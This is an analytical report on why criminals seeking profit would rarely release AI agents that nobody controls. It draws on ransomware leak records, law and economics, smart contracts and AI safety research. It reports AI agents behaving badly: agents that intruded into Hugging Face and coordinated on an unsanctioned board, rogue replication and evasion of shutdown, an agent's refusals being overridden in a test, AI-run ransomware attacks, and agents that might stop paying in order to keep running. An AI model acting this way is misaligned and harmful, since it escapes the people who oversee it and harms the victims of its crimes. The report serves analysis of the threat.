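# Why profit-seeking criminals would rarely want AI agents nobody controls

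## What it means for an AI agent to have no owner

An ownerless AI agent is an AI system that keeps working after everyone has lost the ability to direct, change or stop it. Several writers on AI now treat such agents as a near-term prospect, and some expect crime to be one way the agents would get money to keep running. But a profit-seeking criminal who gave up control of an agent would seem to pay for the equipment and lose the income, since nobody could make the agent hand it over.

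An agent can follow instructions it received before launch and accept none afterwards. LoPucki (2018) noted in *Algorithmic Entities*, a law review article about companies run by software, that the person who starts such a company neither owns nor controls it after launch but chooses its objectives beforehand, and these could include paying that person. An agent can therefore pay someone even if nobody commands it.

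### What an AI agent is

An AI agent, as the term is used here, consists of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) and a program that turns the model's text into actions. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four early agents, described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The program sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action available. The model outputs some reasoning and an action. The program carries out that action on a computer, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model for the next action. This repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck.

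The loop needs a person only at the start. As a precaution, the researchers had human overseers watch their agents and step in when an action might affect the outside world, but the loop runs without the overseers.

### Three ties between launcher and agent

In this report, the launcher is the person or group that sets an agent running. Three things can connect the launcher to the agent afterwards. A command link is any way for the launcher to instruct, change or stop the agent, such as a password or the power to stop paying for its computer. An income channel is any arrangement that sends the agent's proceeds to the launcher. A trace is evidence that connects the agent or its proceeds to the launcher.

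In ordinary crime, command, money and evidence usually go together, because the person who gives the orders also takes the money, and doing both leaves records. But an owner can lose one of these ties and keep the others. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes an imagined owner whose agent trades on a blockchain (a ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly, so that no single operator can shut it down). The agent pays for its own computing and sends the owner the surplus every Friday. The owner directs it with a secret key. If the owner loses that key, nobody can give the agent new instructions, but it keeps trading. If the Friday payments go to an ordinary bank account, the owner no longer commands the agent but still receives the money, and each payment adds a record that points to the owner.

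Now suppose instead that the owner keeps the key and the bank freezes the account. The owner can still stop the agent or set it a different task, but earns nothing, and the frozen account still carries the owner's name. The trace can go missing by itself as well. A launcher who has left no usable evidence can go on both commanding and collecting, which is what an unsolved crime looks like from the inside. (The launcher can rarely be sure of this. People know whether they hold a password and whether money has arrived, but not what an investigator has found.)

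*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a developer could make money from agents they don't control. It describes three ways for agents that copy themselves to handle their earnings. If every copy keeps what it earns in its own wallet, the developer loses both control and income. If all the copies pay into and draw on one shared wallet, the developer can take money out of it. In the third design, which the paper likens to taxation, each copy pays its running costs from a private wallet and, once the balance passes a set threshold, transfers part of the surplus to another wallet that the developer can reach.

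The shared wallet gives the developer a crude form of control as well as income. Agents that cannot pay for computing stop running, so the developer can shut them down by emptying the wallet, but cannot redirect them. The taxation design removes this control because the developer can reach only the surplus. A criminal hoping to make money from an ownerless agent would need the taxation design, which Qu and colleagues describe as a possibility without reporting a trial of it.

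There also has to be a surplus. Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs over some period:

E[R] ≥ C_op

An agent can keep itself running if its income covers its costs, which include running the model, renting servers, paying for outside tools, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. If its income only equals those costs, it can continue indefinitely without ever making money for the person who released it.

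### The software criminals already use

The same ties apply to botnets and worms. A botnet is a set of hijacked computers that take orders from one operator, who might use them to send spam or flood a website with traffic. It is valuable because the operator can command it. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without further human action. Its author may not build in a way to send it instructions, so even a worm with no intelligence can be ownerless.

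Ransomware is software that locks or steals data so that its operator can demand payment. Cash-out is the step that turns stolen value into money the criminal can spend. Before cash-out, a thief with a large haul of card numbers or cryptocurrency is not much richer than before the theft. Likewise, someone who launches an AI agent gains little if its income goes to a wallet they are afraid to touch.

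### Autonomy and ownerlessness

An agent is autonomous when it works without supervision and ownerless when nobody can direct it. People often confuse the two, but an agent can be autonomous without being ownerless. In a 2023 test, Kinniment and colleagues told an agent to obtain a consenting student's university password with a deceptive email. The agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. Apart from overriding ten refusals and fixing a fault in the browsing tool, the researchers left it alone, which was a good deal of autonomy for the time. The agent was still under control throughout, because the overseers intercepted any outgoing email and could have ended the run whenever they liked.

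The same gap appears in a much larger incident. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had found and contained an AI agent inside its systems. The company described the intrusion as driven from end to end by an autonomous agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which coordinated the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

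Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in 2026 that those agents were rogue but not "sovereign", his term for ownerless. They were rogue because they acted without the knowledge or approval of any human. But their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers, and somebody could have cut the power as a last resort. The agents also made no attempt to copy themselves elsewhere or find replacement machines. A sovereign agent would pay for its own computing and would have no single place where a person could shut it down. Ball expects some sovereign agents to support themselves through lawful work, so a sovereign agent need not be rogue.

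Many reports of "fully autonomous" crime show only that no person was steering the agent during the attack. They don't establish whether someone could have stepped in or who stood to collect the proceeds. A criminal can let an agent work unsupervised while keeping the ability to direct or stop it, even if they rarely use it. This arrangement can be called light control. A victim may be unable to tell it from ownerlessness, because the difference is a power that the launcher holds but has not used.

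LoPucki's article draws a legal version of this distinction. It defines an algorithm as controlling a company only if the algorithm makes the company's decisions without human participation. The algorithm's human creator does not count as the controller, provided that the creator "no longer has the ability to modify the algorithm". A creator who could still modify it but chooses not to therefore remains in control. This is a scholar's working definition, not a statutory rule. It is slightly too broad for this report because it includes algorithms whose creators cannot edit the program but can switch off its computer, and those creators still have a command link.

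Someone other than the person who launched an agent may also be able to shut it down. Qu and colleagues grade agents by their independence from human support. At their second level, an agent earns enough to fund itself but still depends on a particular hosting company, which can shut it down however much money it has. At the third level, the agent copies itself across providers, and its lineage survives as long as new copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones. Even their full definition requires only that shutdown by any single actor be "practically difficult". An agent that no person can stop is a limiting case, and Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed.

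A criminal's incentives depend mainly on what happens before the agent becomes fully ownerless, when the launcher's command link fails. A hosting company may still be able to shut down the whole operation at that point. The launcher would be worse off than under either ordinary control or full ownerlessness, because others could stop the agent but the launcher could not steer it away from trouble.

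### Rogue replication

The idea of an agent that supports itself entered AI safety testing largely through METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to make money (for example, through freelance work or cybercrime), use it to get more computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change approach when a strategy fails. Their agents completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks, all of which were easier than replicating and adapting in the real world.

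METR followed this in 2024 with its "rogue replication" threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AI companies have since given autonomous replication less weight in their own rules. According to the same paper, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

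In its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described rogue replication as AI agents' ability to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to keep others from shutting them down. It thought agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to manage this, partly because they would have to work reliably while police and fraud-prevention teams were looking for them.

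That forecast's period has ended. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down, though METR expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. The agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating adversaries. Those weaknesses matter more for an agent nobody controls than for a criminal's tool, because a criminal can supply some of the judgment.

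Some people want to release AI agents that nobody controls for reasons unrelated to profit. In a *Hyperdimensional* essay, Ball mentions meeting people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they are convinced that computation can never be unsafe.

Air and colleagues treat deliberate release by humans separately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. They hold that criminals and state-aligned groups both have incentives to deploy self-replicating agents for offensive cyber operations, sanctions evasion, intelligence collection and keeping access to compromised systems. Most of these uses are valuable only if someone receives the results, such as a person who reads the stolen intelligence or uses the access to a network. They give a criminal good reasons to want an agent that spreads and survives without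 help, but no reason to want one that has stopped taking instructions.

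## The case that profit depends on control

A criminal who still controls an agent can change its instructions when something unexpected happens. Economists who study why firms have owners have explained why this power matters most to whoever keeps the profit, and their reasoning applies fairly well to crime.

### Who decides what the instructions left out

When one person hands decisions to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. (The agent in this theory is a human being, usually a manager.) Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined the costs of such an arrangement as a sum:

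agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and steer the agent, including through budgets, pay and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

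A launcher can test an AI agent and write limits into it before release, and those limits may hold. Once an ownerless agent is running, the launcher can only watch it and can't reduce the loss if it starts wasting money. Even an agent with no selfish aims could lose money by faithfully following its instructions after circumstances have changed.

Better instructions can't fully solve this problem, because nobody can foresee everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, gave the example of a publisher who hires a printer to print a set number of copies of a book and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. Grossman and Hart call the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual rights of control", and they more or less define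 ownership as that power.

Their model has two firms and two dates. At the first date the firms sign a contract, and each manager then makes an investment, a, that is worth most within the relationship. At the second date somebody has to make production decisions, q, that were too complicated to write into the contract. Each manager's benefit depends on their own investment and on the decisions made in both firms:

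B_i = B_i[a_i, φ_i(q_1, q_2)]

Here φ_i is the combined effect of both firms' decisions on firm i. The owner of each firm's assets chooses its q, but the other side can offer money for a different choice. Grossman and Hart assume that this bargaining costs nothing, so the two sides always reach an efficient decision. Ownership determines how they split the gains, and therefore how much each is willing to invest at the start.

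An AI agent's instructions resemble the first contract. If nobody owns the agent, it makes the later decisions itself, and the launcher has no right to overrule it. The launcher is worse off than the publisher, who can at least pay the printer for a second run. The launcher might be able to buy the agent's services, if it sells them, but they would be buying from something they had already paid to build. A launcher who expected this would have less reason to spend money building a good agent.

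Grossman and Hart don't think that more ownership is always better. An owner can't credibly promise to step in only when it would help, and a manager who expects interference may invest less in the business. As Hart later put it in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, residual control rights therefore have a best allocation, like any other good. Sometimes several owners should share them. But this reason for leaving control with someone else carries little weight for software, because a launcher doesn't need to give up the power to overrule an AI agent to keep it motivated.

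The theory doesn't rule out income without control. Grossman and Hart treat payment and ownership as separate questions, and an author can collect royalties without owning a printing press. But the author can complain to the publisher and enforce the contract in court. The launcher of a criminal agent can do neither, and gets only what is left after the agent's running costs. Jensen and Meckling quote the economists Alchian and Demsetz's definition of the classical firm, in which the party entitled to what is left after costs can also renegotiate everyone else's contract. The launcher of an ownerless agent would at best have a right to what is left, without the right to renegotiate.

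### How profitable ransomware groups are run

Leaked internal records show how three large ransomware groups handled this problem. Conti's chats became public in February 2022, Black Basta's in February 2025 and the database behind LockBit's management site in May 2025. These groups ran ransomware as a service, in which a core team builds the software and runs the sites victims deal with, while outside partners called affiliates break into victims' systems for a share of the ransom.

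In one message, a manager at the ransomware group Conti listed the teams under them, which were only part of the organisation. The teams had 81 people, one of whom had yet to start, and cost $146,294 a month in salaries, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the group's leaked chats and the Bitcoin payments they mention. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti ransomware group paint picture* also describes a human resources department, physical offices and bonuses at Conti. Negotiators earned a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransoms victims paid, according to CyberTalk's *Conti ransomware gang has employee of the month program* (2022).

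Conti appears to have been able to afford all this management. *Money Over Morals* traced about $77.9 million in known or likely ransom payments to the group, against $31.2 million in expenses, most of it salaries. The difference overstates the managers' profit, because affiliates took a large part of the ransoms. In payments where the split was visible, the group most often kept 20%. But the study also missed a good deal of income, since the analytics company Chainalysis counted $180 million for Conti in 2021 alone.

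The chats also show how much talking the business required. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, counted 168,740 messages among 450 user accounts over twenty months. In 89% of the account pairs with more than five messages between them, both accounts sent messages, as one would expect if people were reporting back and getting new instructions. Peripheral members came and went, while the most active ones stayed. According to *Money Over Morals*, the five best-connected accounts belonged to managers who controlled payments, operations, developers and versions of the malware.

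Black Basta was stricter. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) reports that its leader had strong authority over members with defined roles, and that the chats indicate members ate, slept and worked in a shared office with limited outside contact. The group reputedly extorted more than $100 million. LockBit was looser, at least by the time of its leak, which came after police had seized its infrastructure in 2024. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports 75 accounts on its management site, 62 of them labelled "newbie". But the administrators still took their cut and could pause an affiliate's account.

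These records are good evidence that large, profitable groups keep control, but weaker evidence that control makes them profitable. A group with hundreds of members needs managers whatever it does, and leaked staff chats can only come from operations that have staff. The records are more useful for showing what the managers did with their authority.

### What control is for

The most obvious use of control is collecting the money. In ransomware as a service, the core team usually processes the payments even though affiliates do the break-ins. Castaño and colleagues traced 19 LockBit addresses that had received ransoms. In 16 cases, between 19% and 20% of the money went to an address apparently belonging to the core team, sometimes almost immediately after the victim paid. An ownerless agent could split the money the same way automatically. But if the launcher loses access to the receiving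 account, nobody can give the agent a new one. The launcher therefore earns money only as long as the payment arrangement made before launch keeps working.

Control also lets a criminal move to better targets. LockBit's affiliates read victims' stolen insurance contracts and bank statements to work out how much the victims could pay. A capable AI agent could do this research without help, so the launcher might lose little by not controlling it. Larger changes of direction are harder to delegate. The people behind Conti had earlier run a ransomware operation called Ryuk, which they paused in March 2020, around when Conti appeared. They brought over leftover money and some of the same methods. An ownerless agent might also abandon a failing business for a better one, but the launcher would have no say and might not get a share of the new income.

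Criminal software also needs maintenance, because it tends to lose value as defenders adapt to it. Conti employed "crypters" to keep antivirus programs from recognising its malware, and the manager's payroll list included sixteen reverse engineers at $23,347 a month. Black Basta's members discussed newly disclosed software flaws within days. This argument will probably weaken as AI improves, because an agent can repair its own tools, which older malware couldn't. But an owner can still replace the model inside an agent when a better one comes out, while an agent nobody controls would have to upgrade itself.

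The records are most informative about how criminals decide when to stop. After a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in May 2021, President Biden threatened action against ransomware networks, and several criminal forums banned ransomware advertisements. The ransomware group REvil announced that its affiliates would need approval for every future target. A launcher can give an agent a list of forbidden targets in advance, but REvil made its rule in response to an event that happened after its affiliates had started work, and a launcher with no control over an agent could not impose a new rule at that stage.

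Members often broke such rules. When a probable Conti affiliate tried to justify attacking a sports treatment centre, one of the group's main developers replied that it didn't allow attacks on healthcare. Conti still attacked Ireland's health service. Scruples don't seem to have been the main reason these groups held back. Black Basta's members recognised that an attack on a large hospital network endangered patients, including children, but kept planning how to collect the ransom. According to Yoshikawa and colleagues, they feared the police. An analyst told Communications of the ACM that the group also appeared to avoid companies in countries friendly to Russia.

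Criminal groups sometimes want to undo an attack. When LockBit's affiliates found that they had hit one Russian organisation and one Russian-speaking victim, they took both cases to the group's boss, who offered free decryptors (the programs that unlock a victim's files) and blamed an infiltrator. The victims complained that the decryptors didn't work, but the boss had the authority to offer them. Someone who launches an agent and gives up control of it can't call off an attack that is about to attract a national police force, or shut the agent down once it has become too notorious to profit from, as some worms did.

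Finally, an owner can defend the business against rivals. In one LockBit negotiation, the victim was confused about who was asking for money, because a different group, RansomHub, had carried out the attack. The affiliate had switched groups and taken the victim's data. In August 2021 an unhappy Conti affiliate published the group's training materials and the addresses of some of its servers. An owner can respond to such betrayals by changing passwords, moving to new servers or revoking someone's access. If a rival tricks an ownerless agent into sending its income elsewhere, whoever launched the agent can't correct it.

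An agent without an owner has some protection from theft, because if it accepts no commands, nobody can steal the password that controls it. LockBit's management site stored its users' passwords in readable form, and in 2025 an intruder copied them all. But an ownerless agent still has money and deals with strangers, some of whom will try to rob or mislead it, and the person who launched it can't intervene.

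### What criminals have delegated to AI

Ransomware operators have a strong financial reason to use AI agents. Affiliates usually keep about 80% of the ransom, as Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender pointed out in The Hacker News' *Why AI does not need to be innovative* (2026), so operators who could replace them with AI could keep all of it. Zugec thought this unlikely to happen soon. The plan appeals to operators because they would own the replacement. If they replaced an affiliate with an agent nobody owned, they would also give up control of the 20% they now keep.

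Zugec also warned that an agent that scans aggressively can stumble into a decoy system and expose infrastructure that took months to build. Some of the article's broader doubts about language models' hacking ability look dated, but this warning concerns the consequences of a mistake more than the model's ability. A careless agent can ruin its owner's operation, which gives the owner a reason to keep control of it.

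The best-documented example of such an arrangement is a September 2026 attack on a group of British schools by an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware operation whose software first appeared in 2023. Bitdefender investigated the attack and concluded that a person had directed it while an AI agent did much of the repetitive work (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*, November 2026).

Bitdefender attributed the retries of failed commands to a model and the choice of the next task to a person, mainly because of the timing. On September 13 the attacker ran a command that didn't do what was wanted, and ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. A version with one small change followed 49 seconds after that, and a complete rewrite using a different tool came another 47 seconds later. A person would normally need longer to rewrite a command than to change one part of it, but across nine retries the delay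 stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however large the change was. Moving on to a new task took minutes, and earlier, simpler commands had come two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading the results and deciding what to do.

The commands also looked machine-written. Some got details of a backup product wrong in ways that suggested the writer was working from memory rather than from the manual, and the attacker's scripts came in numbered revisions. On September 19 the attacker linked the separate networks of several schools, a fiddly job that fails if any setting is wrong. Baciu thought a model would suit this kind of work, but called that an interpretation, not a finding. The step took about three hours and gave the attacker access to 50 machines, 37 of which the attacker then encrypted, according to Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School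 Estate Compromise*.

Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's computer, so it couldn't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text between the model and the schools' systems. If so, the agentic part was less autonomous than it looked, and the human had even more control. Bitdefender may also have overestimated the human's role, since a program can be set to wait several minutes between tasks. This is one company's reading of one attack, but Bitdefender judged that this division of labour "makes economic sense for attackers" and expected it to become more common in 2027.

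Other cases involve more autonomy. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported on JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig described as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from start to finish. Even if that description is accurate, a person may still have had light control over the agent.

Hilt and McArdle of the security company Trend Micro go further. They expect, in the long term, autonomous criminal enterprises that can operate independently of their human creators. They also expect criminal leaders to become designers and teachers of AI systems who are less directly involved in running attacks. These two predictions are easy to reconcile if "independently" means without supervision, because someone who keeps teaching a system can still change what it does, and so has a command link.

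### The cost of supervision

One objection is that supervision takes work, so criminals who adopt agents to save labour might save the most by giving up control of them entirely. Zugec's article partly supports this objection. Human attackers have limited time, so they concentrate on victims who can pay a lot, whereas an automated attack that costs $5 would be worthwhile for a $500 ransom. A criminal running thousands of small attacks can't watch each one.

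A criminal who launches an AI agent can keep light control over it, and this can take very little time. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that large organisations manage the split between owners and managers by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve the decisions and check the results. A criminal can divide the work in the same way, with the agent finding targets and carrying out the attacks and the criminal approving a few important steps and looking at the totals.

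Conti's payroll gives a rough idea of what supervising an agent would cost. Its manager's main team had 52 people and cost $97,447 a month, or just under $1,900 each, which is about $12 an hour for someone working 160 hours a month. At that wage, checking on an agent for an hour every week would cost around $50 a month, and spending five minutes on a $500 ransom would cost $1. Someone trusted to handle the money would expect higher pay. But whoever launches a small operation could do the checking themselves, and one person can supervise many agents.

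Replacing staff with supervised agents would also reduce the agency costs inside criminal groups. The security company PRODRAFT told The Record that internal conflicts had kept Black Basta mostly inactive since the start of 2025, and that some of its operators had collected ransoms without providing working decryptors. An operator with AI agents instead of affiliates would have fewer people to pay and fewer who might cheat or leak the chats. AI could therefore make ownership cheaper without requiring the operator to give up control of the agents.

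With light control, such as a weekly check, a launcher can change a payment address, install a better model or drop an unprofitable kind of fraud. But a weekly check may be too slow to prevent a disaster. The attacker in the 3AM case linked the schools' networks in about three hours, and a launcher who checked weekly would probably have learned of it afterwards. An agent could instead pause and ask before attacking a target such as a hospital or a government. This would work only if the agent recognised the target, but it would prevent some of the worst mistakes, and the launcher would only have to reply occasionally.

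A criminal who keeps light control of an agent can leave it alone while it does well, and so get the same results as someone who launches an ownerless agent, but can also step in when things go badly. A criminal who wants money has reason to give up that power only if the drawbacks of keeping it outweigh the benefits. Since light control takes little work, the main drawback would have to be the risk that investigators use the command link to find the launcher.

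## The case that money can come back without control

Before giving up control of an agent, a launcher can arrange to be paid. If the arrangement holds, the launcher still gets the money after losing the power to redirect the agent. The best-known version of this argument is in LoPucki's article on companies run by software, which is mainly a warning about such companies and only briefly discusses how their founders would profit.

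### A company with nobody in charge

In law, a computer program is property. It can't own anything or sign a contract, but a company can do both. The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out a way to join a program to a company in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). The idea of a company that owns itself was already decades old, but Bitcoin let software hold and spend money without a bank account.

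Bayern's method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of company whose owners are called members. The founder has a program make the company's decisions and arranges for the company to have no members. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the model law lists the provisions that founders can't waive, and this rule isn't among them, so Bayern concluded that a founder could waive it in the company's operating agreement.

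LoPucki doubts that reading and relies on another of Bayern's methods. The founder sets up two companies, puts the same program in charge of both, makes each company the only member of the other, and then withdraws. Each company still has a member, but neither member is human. LoPucki also registered a real Delaware corporation whose charter replaced the board of directors with an LLC. The state accepted it, which suggests that Delaware doesn't require a human director, but doesn't show that a court would uphold a pair of companies that no human owns or runs.

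Some critics expected courts to find a way to stop this. Bayern rejected their objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), and asked in a post on the University of Oxford's law blog how a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously.

Such a company would give a criminal program an identity. LoPucki's example is a program that locks people's data and demands a ransom. It could collect Bitcoin without a company, but it couldn't lease property, open a bank account or deal with legitimate businesses. It could invent a human identity, but someone might discover the fraud at any time. Forming a company is legal and, when LoPucki wrote, cost as little as $70 in some places.

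### Why LoPucki expects them to do best in crime

LoPucki thinks companies run by algorithms would have their greatest advantage over human-run companies in crime, for three reasons. They could be more ruthless, since a program without sympathy can consider things that even a hardened criminal would refuse to do. They would be harder to deter, because the police would have nobody to jail. And they would be easy to copy. If ten jurisdictions were each 90% likely to ban such companies, a program with a company in every one could expect one of them to survive. (Assuming the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.)

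The company's founder may not share these advantages. An agent that ignores threats from the police may earn more for a while, but it may also provoke a response that ends the business, as the leaders of Black Basta seem to have feared. Software that has an owner can also be copied. LoPucki argues that a court can disregard the separation between companies that have the same human controller, so the advantage of having no owner when copying is partly legal.

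Bayern has also argued that software with one willing human collaborator can already do most of what a memberless company could do. LoPucki replies that the human would restrain the software, which is a good reason for the public to worry about ownerless companies. But a criminal who wants the profits is a willing collaborator and may not restrain the software much.

### Five reasons to launch one

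LoPucki lists five motives for launching a company and giving up control of it. The first is terrorism, including raising money for it. The second is to benefit the founder or someone the founder chooses. The third is impact on the world, from philanthropy to pure malice, which might appeal to people who want their wishes carried out after they die. The fourth is curiosity, since people have spent a lot of time and money releasing computer viruses that earned them nothing. The fifth is to avoid liability for what the program does, though this may not work.

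Receiving benefits is the motive that matters most to a profit-seeking criminal. LoPucki suggests that the program could pay "excess funds" to the founder, who would then be like a trust beneficiary with no say in how the trustees run the trust. This contradicts the idea that an agent nobody controls can't make anyone money.

The founder could also benefit indirectly. LoPucki mentions a program that promotes the founder's products, posts reviews, harasses the founder's opponents or manipulates share prices. In some of these cases the agent never has to send the founder anything. If it drives customers away from a rival shop, the founder's ordinary business earns more. The founder would already need such a business, but the agent couldn't withhold that income by keeping its own earnings.

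Bayern noted in 2014 that it might seem "counterintuitive" to set up an independent business when the founder could take the profits instead. He answered that some people would enjoy the technical challenge, and others would want a service that charged only what it cost to run. Neither is a way to make money. LoPucki's benefits motive explains how a founder could make money without control, but not why the founder would prefer this to making money with control. Of the five motives, only avoiding liability gives a profit-seeking founder a reason to give up control.

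### Programs that pay for crimes

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. Marino and Juels (2025) write in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that in most cases nobody can alter or delete it afterwards, including the person who wrote it. Smart contracts are the clearest precedent for a payment rule that keeps operating after its author can no longer control it.

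In 2016 Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi coined the term "criminal smart contract" for a smart contract that rewards a crime. They showed that such contracts could pay for stolen cryptographic keys, leaks of confidential information and murder, as *Bet and Attack* (2020) recounts. Criminals tend not to trust each other, and they can't go to court if someone refuses to pay. With a smart contract, the person who wants the crime deposits the reward in advance. When the contract receives proof that the crime has happened, it pays automatically, and the depositor can't intervene.

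A smart contract can easily check whether somebody has supplied the right cryptographic key, but it can't directly observe events outside the blockchain, so it is harder for it to verify that a crime took place. It depends on services called oracles to supply those facts, which are often messy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a contract that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument, and suggests that an AI model could judge whether someone had done it. A contract could also sell a criminal service and collect the fee.

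Much of what followed the 2016 paper was academic. *Bet and Attack* mentions several later designs, mostly for bribing the people who keep a blockchain running. In 2025, Marino and Juels still treated an assassination bounty as a hypothetical, but they could cite real smart contracts that defraud people. Fraud is easier to automate because the contract handles the victims' money directly and doesn't need proof of what happened elsewhere.

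Forsage, the subject of *Forsage* (2021), was a pyramid scheme in the form of a smart contract. Montana's securities commissioner ordered it to cease and desist in 2021. Such an order can frighten off promoters, but it can't remove the program from the blockchain. People did promote Forsage, and in 2020 an official channel released videos with titles such as "Earn Ethereum Daily!" The example shows that criminals can let a program that nobody can alter handle their money, but it doesn't show that such a program would find victims without human help.

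A smart contract is therefore a partial solution for someone who launches an AI agent. It could divide the agent's income by a fixed rule that the agent couldn't change and send the launcher a share. But the contract governs only the money that reaches it, so an agent that can open a second wallet can ask its customers or victims to pay there instead.

### Losing most of the agents

A launcher might not mind if many agents failed or stopped paying, as long as they were cheap enough. Suppose that launching an agent costs c and that a successful one sends back s over its lifetime. The launcher breaks even when the share of agents that succeed is

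p = c / s

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) suggests how small c might become. It describes a prototype in which a language model carries out a ransomware attack from start to finish. Each run used about 23,000 tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and cost about $0.70 at the price of OpenAI's GPT-5. A single $500 ransom would pay for more than 700 runs. Using a smaller model on the attacker's own computer could eliminate the fee.

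Human criminals can't afford to fail that often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes a 2021 estimate that ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month. The paper calls the figure questionable because the size and type of group are unclear, but Conti spent more than that on payroll alone. The 2021 estimate is based on a hypothetical group that attacks ten companies at a time and finds only one that can pay, so that victim has to cover the cost of all ten attacks.

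In October 2025, Anthropic had AI agents look for flaws in 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The agent that used GPT-5 found two flaws and wrote attacks that took $3,694 in simulation. Its model fees were $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so it came out $218 ahead even though more than 99.9% of the contracts yielded nothing. If it had found only one flaw of average value, it would have lost about $1,600.

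Both figures cover only the fees for running a model on a particular task. An ownerless agent would also need servers between jobs and enough money to keep running until it earned income. If the agent failed, the launcher would lose whatever was left of that money. So a launch would cost more than $0.70 or $1.22, though it could still cost far less than employing people.

The agents would also tend to fail together. A thousand copies of one agent would use the same model and the same tricks, and might all send money to the same address, so a single security update or frozen account could stop every payment at once. Extra copies bring diminishing returns too. If Anthropic had run a second identical agent on the same contracts, the second agent might well have found the same two flaws.

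Criminals can more easily tolerate losing agents that are cheap, but the low price gives them no reason to lose agents on purpose. A criminal who keeps control pays just as little for each attempt and can also repair the agents that fail. The argument for giving up control is strongest when even a few minutes of human attention to an agent would cost more than the agent earns.

### Whether the agent keeps paying

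An agent that succeeds may also stop paying the launcher, because nobody can make an ownerless agent follow the payment rule. If it keeps its money on a public blockchain, the launcher may be able to watch its balance grow after the payments stop, but be unable to do anything about it.

One problem is that the agent has to pay its own bills first, and an instruction to send back the surplus doesn't define surplus. Suppose the launcher uses the taxation design that Qu and colleagues describe and tells the agent to pass on part of whatever it holds above $1,000. If server prices rise sharply, that reserve may be too small, and the agent could pay the launcher and then go broke. If the launcher instead lets the agent choose its own reserve, even a loyal agent could put off paying for as long as it expects trouble. A cautious human manager might do the same, but the manager's employer could overrule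 that decision.

LoPucki quotes the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's argument that an AI can change its objectives only in ways that its initial programming allows. This is more reassuring when the payment rule is a line of ordinary code than when the agent is a language model, because training may not have given the model quite the goals its developers wanted. Marino and Juels add that money is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system with some other aim may still try to accumulate it. An agent told both to keep running and to pay the launcher has some reason to put running first, since it can't make future payments if it shuts down.

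Copying could make the payments less reliable. LoPucki points out that copies of a program contain the same code, so they should all keep paying. But agents that learn from experience or design their own successors needn't stay identical. Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which AI agents hold their own wallets, issue crypto tokens to pay for their computing and breed successor agents. Researchers who studied it found that the descendants' behaviour diverged, and that some lines survived while others died out.

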